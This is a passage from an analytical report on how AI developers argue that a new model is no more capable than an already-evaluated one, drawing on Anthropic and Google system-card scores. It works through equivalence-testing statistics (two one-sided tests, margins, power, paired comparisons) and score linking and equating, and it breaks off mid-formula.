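| LAB-Bench: figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long-Form Virology Task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long-Form Virology Task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Screening, criterion 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Screening, criterion 4 | 0.50 | slightly lower |
| Screening, other three criteria | 1 | 1 |

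Whether a candidate scores lower than the reference on most tests can depend on what counts as one test. By Anthropic's count, Haiku 4.5 was clearly lower on three of the five evaluations (LAB-Bench, the virology questions and Task 2), so it would pass a rule that required lower scores on most tests. But each long-form task has a part on sequence design and a part on protocol design, and the screening test has five criteria. If every published part counts separately, Haiku is lower on five, equal on three and higher on six, so it would fail.

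A second possible rule is that the candidate must score lower on average. Over the seven scores for LAB-Bench, the virology questions and the long-form tasks, Haiku averages 0.506 and Sonnet 4 averages 0.550, so Haiku passes again. Adding the screening test as an eighth score doesn't change the result, whatever Sonnet 4 scored on criterion 4. But without Task 2, Haiku averages 0.562 and Sonnet 4 averages 0.545, so Haiku fails.

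The strictest rule requires the candidate to score no higher on any test, which is close to the EU Code's requirement. Haiku fails this rule on the LAB-Bench figures, Task 1 and two of the screening criteria. It could pass with a margin only if that margin were at least 0.16, the size of the gap on Task 1. Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had judged to need ASL-3, scored 0.85 on that task. A margin of 0.16 would not be negligible, because it would cover almost two thirds of the difference in score between a model with the lighter safeguards and one with the stricter ones.

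Anthropic wasn't bound by any of these rules. It used its own policy to decide whether Haiku 4.5 was below the ASL-3 threshold, not whether the model met the Code's conditions. It considered the results "in aggregate" and concluded that ASL-2 was enough. On the harder tests Anthropic used for ASL-4, Haiku 4.5 always scored clearly below Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also explained why it discounted the higher scores. Haiku's lead on Task 1 came mainly from sequence design, where it still scored well below Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. It did badly on sequence design in Task 2, so Anthropic concluded that it wasn't "robustly capable" of such work. In the screening test, Sonnet 4 had already scored at or near the maximum on four of the five criteria. On the fifth, Haiku scored slightly higher than earlier models but didn't pass reliably.

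The published component scores support Anthropic's focus on sequence design. Each overall score on the long-form tasks is, to within rounding, the product of a sequence score and a protocol score. Haiku's 0.17 on Task 2, for example, is 0.19 for sequences times 0.87 for protocols. The two models' protocol scores barely differ, so the gaps between their overall scores come mostly from sequence design, where Haiku led by 0.87 to 0.70 on Task 1 and trailed by 0.19 to 0.69 on Task 2.

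It is reasonable to call such a model unreliable, but that doesn't settle whether it is less dangerous, because a person with one project cares only about how well the model does on that project. Anthropic also examined the unexpectedly high scores more closely than the unexpectedly low one. A drop from 0.87 to 0.19 between two tasks of the same kind could reflect a real weakness or a problem with the test. In a milder case in 2026, limits on outside databases stopped Claude Sonnet 5 from completing a few subtasks of Task 1, and Anthropic decided that the model's slightly lower score wasn't evidence of a true decline. The same doubt about Haiku's Task 2 score would have mattered more, since the average depends on it.

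The argument also relies on Anthropic having been right about Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 both scored well above the human expert average on the virology questions, which Anthropic gives as 0.221 in its later card for Sonnet 5.

### Placing Claude Sonnet 5 among stronger and weaker models

By mid-2026, Anthropic had models at several levels of capability, so it could place a new one between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, does this for cyber capabilities. The company gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, on the grounds that it was less capable than both and far less capable than Mythos 5. These safeguards automatically block requests for clearly malicious work and for risky work such as developing attack code, but allow tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities, which defenders do routinely.

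Anthropic ran four tests with the safeguards off. ExploitBench uses 16 milestones to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack on a browser's JavaScript engine. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In CyberGym, it has to reproduce known flaws, and in Firefox 147, it has to turn known crashes into working exploits.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
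|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average milestones reached | 3.07 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.80 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 31.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 80.0% |
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% | 78.1% | far above Sonnet 5 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 88.4% |

The order isn't perfectly consistent. Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor on CyberGym. On OSS-Fuzz it succeeded on fewer targets than Opus 4.8, but it reached a grade of 0.8 out of 1 on its two best targets, while Opus 4.8 never got beyond 0.6. Sonnet 5 would therefore fail a rule that required it to be no better than Opus 4.8 in any respect.

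The argument for Sonnet 5 is stronger than the one for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 the same safeguards as two mostly stronger models rather than using the comparison to justify a lighter category than theirs. Sonnet 5 was also far below the next level up. On Firefox 147, Mythos 5 produced 221 full exploits in 250 attempts, and Sonnet 5 produced none. A small mistake about whether Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 was stronger would therefore hardly matter. Anthropic also reran three of the tests with the default safeguards on, and Sonnet 5 scored zero on all of them.

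The same card uses all three kinds of equivalence claim in other domains. Anthropic already treats models such as Sonnet 4.6 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. It argues that Sonnet 5 is broadly more capable than those models and so needs strong safeguards too. This at-least-as-capable claim is cautious, because Anthropic was never certain that Sonnet 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

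For novel weapons, Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 "comparable" to Opus 4.8 and concludes, as it did for Opus 4.8, that the model gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. This amounts to a claim of two-sided equivalence, and the evidence for it is uneven. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on the virology questions (0.45 against 0.47) but did better at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. In a separate test, its best RNA sequence designs were worse than those of Sonnet 4.6.

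For automated AI research, Anthropic claims that Sonnet 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5, which hadn't crossed the threshold. Sonnet 5 scored lower on all five tasks in the card, often by a wide margin. On a task that involves speeding up language model training, it averaged a 26-fold speedup, compared with 70-fold for Mythos 5. The comparison meets the strictest of the three rules, not all of which Haiku 4.5's biology scores satisfied. Anthropic saw no need to repeat the staff survey it had used for stronger models.

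Later cards continue this practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. In its summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, released in September and October, Anthropic (2026) draws conclusions about these models from the larger Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on "most" tests and scored slightly lower on a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single number (167.93 against 169.12). Anthropic therefore uses both of the more lenient rules, and its summary gives no margin of error for the 1.19-point gap.

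Anthropic also used the comparison to choose Sonnet 5.5's safeguards. It estimated that the model's ability to help with novel weapons was similar to or below that of the older Opus 5, and well below that of Opus 5.5. It used the filters built for Opus 5 instead of the broader ones for Opus 5.5, which also restrict some biology research. If the estimate is too low, Sonnet 5.5 has lighter safeguards than it needs. Haiku 5.5 also got the Opus 5 filters, after only automated tests. It beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but Anthropic gave this little weight because the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. This resembles the 2025 reasoning that a high score on one step counts for less if the model fails at the next.

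### Variants of one model

Sometimes two products are equally capable because they are the same model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model and covers both in a single card. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to a small number of trusted partners. One set of capability tests can cover both, as long as the tests use the version without the extra safeguards. Anthropic still needs separate evidence that Fable 5's safeguards work and that it can restrict Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

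A shared base isn't always enough to justify skipping a full evaluation. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on the same core as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but describes the Cyber version as its most capable cybersecurity model and released it to selected defenders with looser cyber safeguards. A finding about the ordinary version's cyber capabilities therefore doesn't automatically apply to the Cyber version.

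OpenAI's fixed tiers leave it less room to argue that a sibling model's evaluation covers a new model. OpenAI also gives some variants their own system cards, such as the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

### The case for lighter testing

Developers have a reasonable case for not evaluating every model in full. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these evaluations are meant to find out whether a model has any of the dangerous capabilities its developer specified in advance. If a stronger model has none of them, a weaker one shouldn't either, so a full evaluation of the weaker model would use experts' time to confirm an expected result.

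Frequent releases add to the case for not fully evaluating every new model. Shao (2026) reports in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Google was releasing its smaller models at a record pace. If Google had started an eight-week trial like Hong and colleagues' when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, participants would still have been in the laboratory when 3.8 Flash came out. Anthropic chose automated tests for Haiku 4.5 partly because they are fast and repeatable, and it may skip human trials for any model that doesn't advance the frontier.

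The tests developers skip may be the ones that would change their minds. Expert red teaming, one of the expensive methods, led Google DeepMind to conclude that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Automated tests alone might not have revealed this. Anthropic reports a similar limitation in its DNA screening test: it isn't confident that small differences between models' scores reflect differences in what people could do with them in practice. Developers therefore can't rely on such a test to show that one model is slightly weaker than another.

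Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that system cards have become part of how developers account to the public for their models, even when the evidence that matters most to a release is not public. For Google's Flash models, that evidence includes the new model's scores in the dangerous domains and how large an increase Google would have considered material. Outsiders can check the general benchmark scores, but Google concedes that its newer models have improved on those.

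Anthropic's cards allow a much better check because they include Haiku 4.5's scores, which Anthropic published without revealing the questions. Anyone can apply a stricter rule to those scores and see which tests the model fails. But outsiders can't inspect the model's answers to learn why it did so badly on Task 2. Anthropic also gave no margins of error for the biology scores, so readers can't tell whether the difference between 0.32 and 0.36 on the virology questions is real or noise.

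## How much evidence does it take to show that two models perform alike?

Luck affects every benchmark score. A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and a different set of equally good questions would give a different score. As a result, even identical models rarely tie, and a tie can occur when one model is better. Anyone who wants to skip a test because two models' scores are close needs to know how large the true difference could be.

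### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 32 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. Haiku solved 15 and Sonnet 4 solved 22. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, according to a standard significance test that treats the results as independent samples. The usual cut-off is 5%, so a researcher could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, even though Sonnet 4 solved nearly 50% more challenges. The test result doesn't show whether the models are alike or 32 challenges are too few to separate them.

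Drug companies used to rely on the same test to argue that a generic drug matched the original, with the added condition that the study had to have an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this leads to absurd results. In an example where differences of up to 20 units are acceptable, two studies have the same observed difference of 10 units, but the first has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 6 and the second has a standard error of 2. The first study passes and the second fails, although the second is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

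A statistically significant difference also doesn't prove that two things aren't equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether AI models do equally well on puzzles in English and in Korean, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models in the analysis passed, although four showed a significant difference between the languages, which was at most 4.8 points.

Anthropic used the weaker kind of evidence for one step of its case for Haiku 4.5. It published scores for one snapshot of the model and released another, which "did not perform statistically significantly differently". The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the snapshots were equally capable, but relying on it probably did little harm here because the published scores came from the strongest snapshot.

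### Two one-sided tests

The method that Schuirmann defended reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the difference is too large, and the data have to show otherwise. Let D be the candidate's true score minus the reference's, and m the equivalence margin. The procedure tests two assumptions:

- D ≤ −m (the candidate is too weak)
- D ≥ +m (the candidate is too strong)

Each test allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting its assumption. If the data reject both, D lies between −m and +m, and the models are equivalent within the margin.

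In practice, evaluators can do both tests at once by calculating a 90% confidence interval for D and checking whether all of it lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves out 5% at its own end. The one-sided claims need only one end of the interval:

- no more capable: the upper end is below +m
- at least as capable: the lower end is above −m
- two-sided equivalence: both

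Under these rules, a study that is too small can't pass. In Schuirmann's example, once the standard error exceeds about 11 units, even an observed difference of zero can't show equivalence within 20 units. He criticised a rival method because it lacked this property. That method could combine two tests with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, each useless as evidence, into a p-value of 0.04 and a finding of equivalence.

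Failing the procedure doesn't show that two models differ, and many comparisons establish neither equivalence nor a difference. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected two sets of public results comparing compressed models with their originals. The newer set has 309 comparisons, of which 17% showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% were too imprecise to show either.

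### Where should the margin come from?

Schuirmann wrote that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics set the margin, "not ... the statistician". To test a generic drug, researchers give healthy volunteers the generic and the original on separate occasions, in random order, and measure the total and peak amounts that reach the blood. According to *Guidance for Industry*, an earlier document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages should usually fall between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric for ratios, since 80% is 1 divided by 1.25. *General Guidances* calls ordinary testing for "no difference" inappropriate here and leaves the limits to the judgement of the FDA's Division of Bioequivalence. The FDA finalised its current advice, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), in May.

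AI regulators could follow this system in not letting the company that wants to pass choose the limits, but they can't reuse its numbers. Doctors have some idea of how a 20% change in the amount of a drug in the blood affects a patient, but nobody knows nearly as well how a five-point change on a virology benchmark affects the risk of an attack.

As the Heron example showed, the reference model's score plus the margin has to stay below the danger threshold. The margin has to be smaller when the reference's true score may be higher than its measured score. If the threshold is 50 and the reference scores 40 but its true score could plausibly be 44, the margin has to be below six points rather than ten.

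Evaluators should also ask which tasks the extra points could come from. If five tasks in a 100-task benchmark are complete attacks and the reference model can't finish any of them, a five-point margin would clear a candidate that finishes all five. A benchmark like that needs a separate condition for the dangerous tasks, because no margin on the total score would be both practical and safe.

Researchers who compare AI models for other purposes often take margins from the test itself. NOLLI's 10-point margin matches the tolerance it used to sort puzzles by difficulty. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two tools for reading a model's internal states, sets its margin at twice a tolerance measured in its own data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a 5-point margin in advance and repeats the analysis at 3 and 7, so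 readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice. That is good practice for a safety case too, but we can't tell from any of these margins how much extra capability would be harmful.

Published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original usually give no margin. Singh audited 16 such claims, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". In the audit, the choice of margin also affected how many evaluations were large enough to support their claims. With the 2-point margin that Singh had registered beforehand, one of 12 was too small. When Singh instead used each source's largest reported difference as the margin, five were too small. Singh later withdrew the second analysis because those differences were measured results that nobody had adopted as margins.

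### Two comparisons of Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4

On Cybench, Haiku 4.5 solved 46.9% of the challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 68.8%, a difference of −21.9 points. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of challenges. This gives 12.0 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from about −42 to −2.

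The whole interval is below zero, so the result supports the claim that Haiku is no more capable than Sonnet 4 on challenges like these, even with a margin of zero. It doesn't support two-sided equivalence unless the margin is more than 42 points, and it can't show that Haiku is at least as capable. The data are fairly good evidence that Haiku is weaker, though a careless reader might have summarised them as "no significant difference".

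The formula is only approximate for so few challenges. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. For single scores, they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples. Combining the two models' Wilson intervals gives a range of about −40 to −1.6 for the Cybench difference, which narrowly excludes zero, so the conclusion still holds.

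The other comparison uses the hard subset of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Haiku solved an average of 16.45 out of 45 problems (36.6%) and Sonnet 4 an average of 15.4 out of 42 (36.7%). Anthropic describes the scores as very similar, but the same formula gives an interval of about 17 points either way. The data are compatible with Haiku being much worse or much better, so they wouldn't establish any of the three claims at a margin of 10 points.

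The models also faced different numbers of problems, 42 for Sonnet 4 and 45 for Haiku. If Haiku's set included all of Sonnet 4's, Haiku's average on the shared problems could be anywhere from 32.0%, if it always solved the other three, to 39.2%, if it never did. So despite the tie, Haiku could be almost five points behind Sonnet 4 on the shared problems or 2.5 points ahead. Anthropic could settle this by publishing both models' scores on those 42 problems.

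Haiku's own score was better evidence than its tie with Sonnet 4 that it was below Anthropic's 50% threshold on this test. The 90% interval for that score runs from about 25% to 48%, just below the threshold. Comparing a model with a fixed threshold is easier than comparing it with another model, because only one score is uncertain. The comparison with Sonnet 4 couldn't have justified the same conclusion, because Sonnet 4 was only 13 points below the threshold and the interval for the difference extended to 17 points, enough to put Haiku above it.

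### How many questions are enough?

Power is the chance that a test will confirm a claim that is true. If the two models are equally good, the number of questions needed per model is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + z)² / m²

where p is the score and z depends on the power. For 80% power, z is 0.84 for a one-sided claim and 1.28 for two-sided equivalence, which needs more questions because luck in either direction can spoil the result. With scores near 50%, where the noise is greatest, two-sided equivalence takes about 1,700 questions per model for a margin of 5 points and about 430 for 10 points. A no-more-capable claim takes about 1,240 and 310. Halving the margin always quadruples the number of questions.

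These figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the candidate is really 2 points better than the reference, only 3 points of a 5-point margin remain, and the no-more-capable claim takes about 3,400 questions. If the candidate is really 5 points worse, about 310 are enough. This helps developers of small models, since it takes fairly few questions to clear a model that is clearly weaker than a larger one in the same family.

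A regulator might also think that a 5% chance of clearing a model exactly at the margin is too high when the risk is a biological weapon. Lowering that chance to 1% raises the number of questions needed for a 5-point margin from about 1,240 to about 2,000.

Most dangerous capability evaluations are much smaller than this. An evaluation with 32 questions per model and scores near 50% cannot show two-sided equivalence for any margin below about 21 points, even if the scores are identical. A developer who chose a margin wide enough for such a test would have to ignore differences as large as the one between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.

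### Using the same questions for both models

Evaluators can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers question by question, so that neither model gets an easier set by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain "free" because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

If every answer is either right or wrong and the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share that only one model gets right. Questions on which the models agree add no noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case for compressed models, in which scores are near 50% and the models disagree on 10% of questions. The variance (the square of the standard error) is then a fifth of what the formula for independent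 samples gives.

Two separately trained models disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, pairing roughly halves the variance. Singh's compressed models disagreed with their originals on a median of 12% of questions. The table applies these figures to models that score near 50%, again with 80% power and no true difference.

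| Comparison | No more capable, 5 points | Two-sided, 5 points | No more capable, 10 points | Two-sided, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 1,240 | 1,710 | 310 | 430 |
| Same questions, typical pair of models | 620 | 860 | 155 | 215 |
| Same questions, compressed copy | 300 | 410 | 75 | 105 |

Singh has published a table of this kind for 11 benchmarks, with a margin of 2 points. It lists 749 questions for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 2,164 for MMLU, an easier general-knowledge test. MMLU needs more because compression changed more answers on it. Both numbers are too low for their stated purpose. Singh's formula gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, but both have to succeed, and when the true difference is zero, both do only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power for the two tests together takes almost 40% more questions, about 1,040 for GPQA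 and 3,000 for MMLU.

Anthropic hasn't published the results of individual Cybench challenges, so outsiders can't do the paired calculation. The totals are consistent with a wide range of intervals. If Sonnet 4 solved everything that Haiku solved and seven more, the 90% interval is −34 to −10 points. If Haiku solved ten challenges that Sonnet 4 couldn't, the interval is −48 to +4, and the data no longer show, with a margin of zero, that Haiku is no more capable than Sonnet 4. The first case is closer to what one would expect of two models from the same company, but only the individual results can confirm it. They would also show whether Haiku could complete attacks that Sonnet 4 couldn't.

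Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions on which the two models are unlikely to disagree, which saves money without hiding a decline. Someone testing for equivalence would then have to widen the margin, because if half the questions are dropped and all the disagreements remain, a 5-point difference on the full test becomes a 10-point difference on the shorter one.

A paired comparison also requires scoring both models the same way. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's output on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model's score rose from 23% to 57%. That 34-point difference is far larger than any margin discussed here, and adding more questions would not correct it.

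### Repeated runs and related tasks

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs cut the variance of a score by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the remaining noise.

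The gain is often larger when repeated runs and pairing are combined. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions. With independent samples and one run, two models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Anthropic averaged Haiku's SWE-bench results over repeated runs, so the 17-point interval, which assumes one attempt per problem, is probably too wide. On Cybench, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. This is a sensible way to look for the limit of a model's ability, but it doesn't distinguish a model that succeeds once from one that succeeds every time.

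Repeated runs of the same questions can't show how a model would do on other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the test might have contained. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, so its uncertainty intervals are wider. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of results for 22 models, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

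The same distinction applies to claims of equivalence. With enough runs, a developer could show that two models' accuracies on 32 particular challenges are within a percentage point of each other. An attacker won't be limited to those 32, so a safety case almost always needs generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues estimate it with generalized linear mixed models, which give each question its own difficulty and each model its own ability. These make better use of the same data but require more assumptions about the questions.

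Related questions cause another problem, because ten questions about one virus or one piece of software tell evaluators less than ten unrelated ones. If the questions come in groups of k and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group, the variance is larger by a factor of about

1 + (k − 1)ρ

Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. A score on 100 problems had a typical error of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates.

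SWE-bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 software projects. The effect there is milder, but Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects provide only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Haiku's interval on the hard subset stopped less than two points short of the 50% threshold, so a modest grouping effect could widen it past the threshold. When a test draws on very few sources, its results aren't enough to estimate how much the sources differ, so Qiu recommends using earlier models' results on the same benchmark. In a comparison of two models, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on tasks from the same project. Pairing the scores by task accounts for a project that is hard for both models, but not for one at which the candidate is unusually good.

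### Passing on every benchmark

The EU Code's condition covers every relevant benchmark. The statistical method for such a claim is an intersection-union test, in which evaluators test each benchmark separately at the usual 5% level and accept the claim only if the candidate passes all of them. The two one-sided tests follow the same principle, since both have to succeed.

Running many tests usually increases the chance of a false positive, so researchers correct for this by making each test stricter. An intersection-union test doesn't need this correction. If the candidate is too capable on one benchmark, evaluators can wrongly accept the claim only if the candidate passes the test on that benchmark, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Adding more benchmarks can lower the chance of wrongly accepting the claim but can't raise it.

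Requiring a candidate to pass every benchmark reduces statistical power. If a candidate that should pass has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent benchmarks, it has a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that to 80% requires about 96% power on each benchmark. To show that the candidate is no more capable than the reference model, with a margin of 5 points and independent samples, this means about 2,250 questions per benchmark instead of 1,240. Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so the loss of power is smaller in practice.

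With a margin of zero, even an exact copy of the reference model would almost always fail the rule. If a developer just compares scores and requires the candidate to score no higher on any of five benchmarks, the copy has about a 50% chance of passing each one, ignoring ties, and about a 3% chance of passing all five. So Haiku 4.5 scoring at least as high as Sonnet 4 on one or more biology tests doesn't by itself show that it was more capable. If the developer uses one-sided statistical tests instead, the copy passes each one 5% of the time and all five about once in three million attempts.

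A rule that rejects identical models gives developers a reason to get around it. They could run fewer benchmarks, leave out one the candidate failed, or repeat a test until the score is low enough. A positive margin based on risk, with enough questions to make passing realistic, removes much of that incentive. The list of benchmarks also has to be fixed before testing starts, because the 5% guarantee applies only if every benchmark that matters is on it.

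### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

Sometimes a developer or customer wants to know whether a model is the same one that evaluators tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a public model name can stay the same while the company changes the model's weights, its safety filters or the computers it runs on. An equivalence result for an earlier version may therefore not apply to the current one.

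*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test for whether two services' outputs differ. The tester sends the same prompts to both services, collects many answers from each and measures how different the two collections are. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, the tester rejects the assumption that both services give each possible answer with the same probability. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights or an answer key.

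*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave statistically different outputs from the official versions on sets of mathematics and science questions.

Having the same distribution of outputs is a much stricter standard than equal capability. Two models that solve the same problems but explain them in different words are equally capable, yet they would fail the test given enough answers. Kübler and colleagues note that even a single model can give different answers on different hardware, because small rounding errors build up. Singh found 145 pairings of a compressed model and a task where the score exactly matched the original model's. In 128 of them, the two models had got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers changed from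 right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. If an update fails the test, the developer knows only that the outputs changed and still has to find out whether the model became more dangerous.

Passing the test doesn't prove that two models are the same. The test starts by assuming that they are, so almost any model will pass if the tester collects only a few answers. Every "no significant difference" result has this weakness. The test also covers only the prompts that the tester sent. A model that behaves identically on school mathematics could have had further training in virology, so *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller is serving the real model.

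## How can scores from different tests be put on one scale?

The calculations in the last section mostly assume that both models took the same test, but often they didn't. Evaluators replace questions that have leaked onto the internet or become too easy, so the reference model may have taken last year's version of a test and the candidate may have taken this year's. If the reference scored 71 and the candidate scored 65, the gap may be because the candidate is weaker or because the new version is harder.

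The obvious solution is to give the reference model the new version of the test too. This may be impractical if the developer has withdrawn the model, if outside evaluators no longer have access to a copy without safeguards, or if experts have to grade the answers, since testing two models then costs about twice as much as testing one. In those cases, evaluators have to estimate what the candidate would have scored on last year's test.

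Educational testers have had this problem for about a century. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces it to the First World War, when the US Army gave recruits an intelligence test, the Army Alpha, in several versions to prevent cheating. The SAT, an American university admissions exam, has a different version for each major test date, and a score of 600 has to mean about the same on all of them.

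### Prediction, alignment and equating

Linking is any method of relating scores on one test to scores on another. *Linking and Equating* (Holland and Dorans, 2006) divides these methods into prediction, scale alignment and equating.

Prediction uses someone's score on one test to make the best guess at their score on another. The tests don't have to measure the same thing, since a reading score can help predict a mathematics score. But testers need people who took both tests, and the predictions may be wrong for people unlike them.

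Scale alignment pairs scores that rank equally within a group. If 1200 on one exam and 25 on another are each higher than 75% of the group's scores, the two are paired. When the exams have similar uses but different content, testers call the result a concordance. The best-known example links the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admissions exams. Moses notes that the right concordance differs between men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total in question but only a quarter of the ACT total. Two cyber tests would have the same problem if one gave more weight to finding software flaws and the other to exploiting them, because the right conversion would depend on which a model was better at.

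Equating is the strictest kind of linking. It adjusts for unintended differences in difficulty between forms of one test that have the same specification and testing conditions. After equating, scores from the two forms are interchangeable for any purpose.

A revised AI test may not qualify for equating, because evaluators often make it harder on purpose to keep up with better models. A harder test is more like the next school year's test than another form of the SAT. Vertical scaling puts tests for different school years on one scale, but the result depends on the content testers choose. If schools teach division in the third and fourth years, a scale with many division questions shows fast progress in those years and slow progress later. Moses cites a description of such scales as a "ruler that bends" and says that scores from different levels aren't interchangeable.

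### Who takes which test?

To link two tests, evaluators need data that separates the tests' difficulty from the ability of the people or models that took them. They can get this data in several ways.

The most direct way is to give both tests to the same group. Any difference in average scores then comes from the tests, and evaluators can check whether people who do well on one do well on the other. Tiredness or practice can affect people's scores on the second test, so testers often have half the group take the tests in the opposite order.

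Another way is to randomly assign each person to one of the two tests. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally able, but it needs many more test takers to reach the same precision.

If the groups are different and no model took both tests, evaluators need anchor items, which are questions that appear in both tests. Suppose last year's models averaged 60% on last year's test and this year's models averaged 60% on the revised one. On the anchor items, last year's models averaged 50% and this year's averaged 65%. This year's models did better on the shared questions but had the same overall average, so the revised test must be harder.

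To estimate how much harder one test is than the other, evaluators must make assumptions about scores they never saw. One method, chaining, uses this year's group of models to convert scores on the revised test to the anchor scale, then uses last year's group to convert those to scores on last year's test. It assumes that each conversion would also hold for the other group. Another method, poststratification, estimates how each group would have done on the test it didn't take. It assumes that models with the same anchor score would do equally well whichever group they came from. According to Moses, poststratification is usually more accurate when the groups are similar, and chaining when they differ a lot. Successive generations of AI models differ a lot, which favours chaining.

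All these methods depend on good anchors. A long-standing rule is to use at least 20 anchor items, or 20% of the test. The anchors should cover the same content as the whole test, have about the same average difficulty and, if they count towards the score, appear in similar positions in both versions. Anchors that were all easy questions about biology facts couldn't show whether the laboratory planning tasks had become harder.

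### Converting a score

Suppose one group of models took both last year's test and the revised test. They averaged 60 on last year's test, with a standard deviation (how widely scores spread around the average) of 12, and 50 on the revised test, with a standard deviation of 15. The candidate scored 65 on the revised test, and the reference scored 71 on last year's.

Let x be a score on the revised test and y the matching score on last year's, with averages μ_X and μ_Y and standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y. Mean equating corrects only for the difference in averages:

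y = x − μ_X + μ_Y

The revised test is 10 points harder on average, so the candidate's 65 becomes 75. Linear equating also corrects for the difference in spread:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

The candidate scored 15 points, or one standard deviation, above the average on the revised test. On last year's test, a score one standard deviation above the average is 72.

Equipercentile equating matches ranks:

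y = G⁻¹[F(x)]

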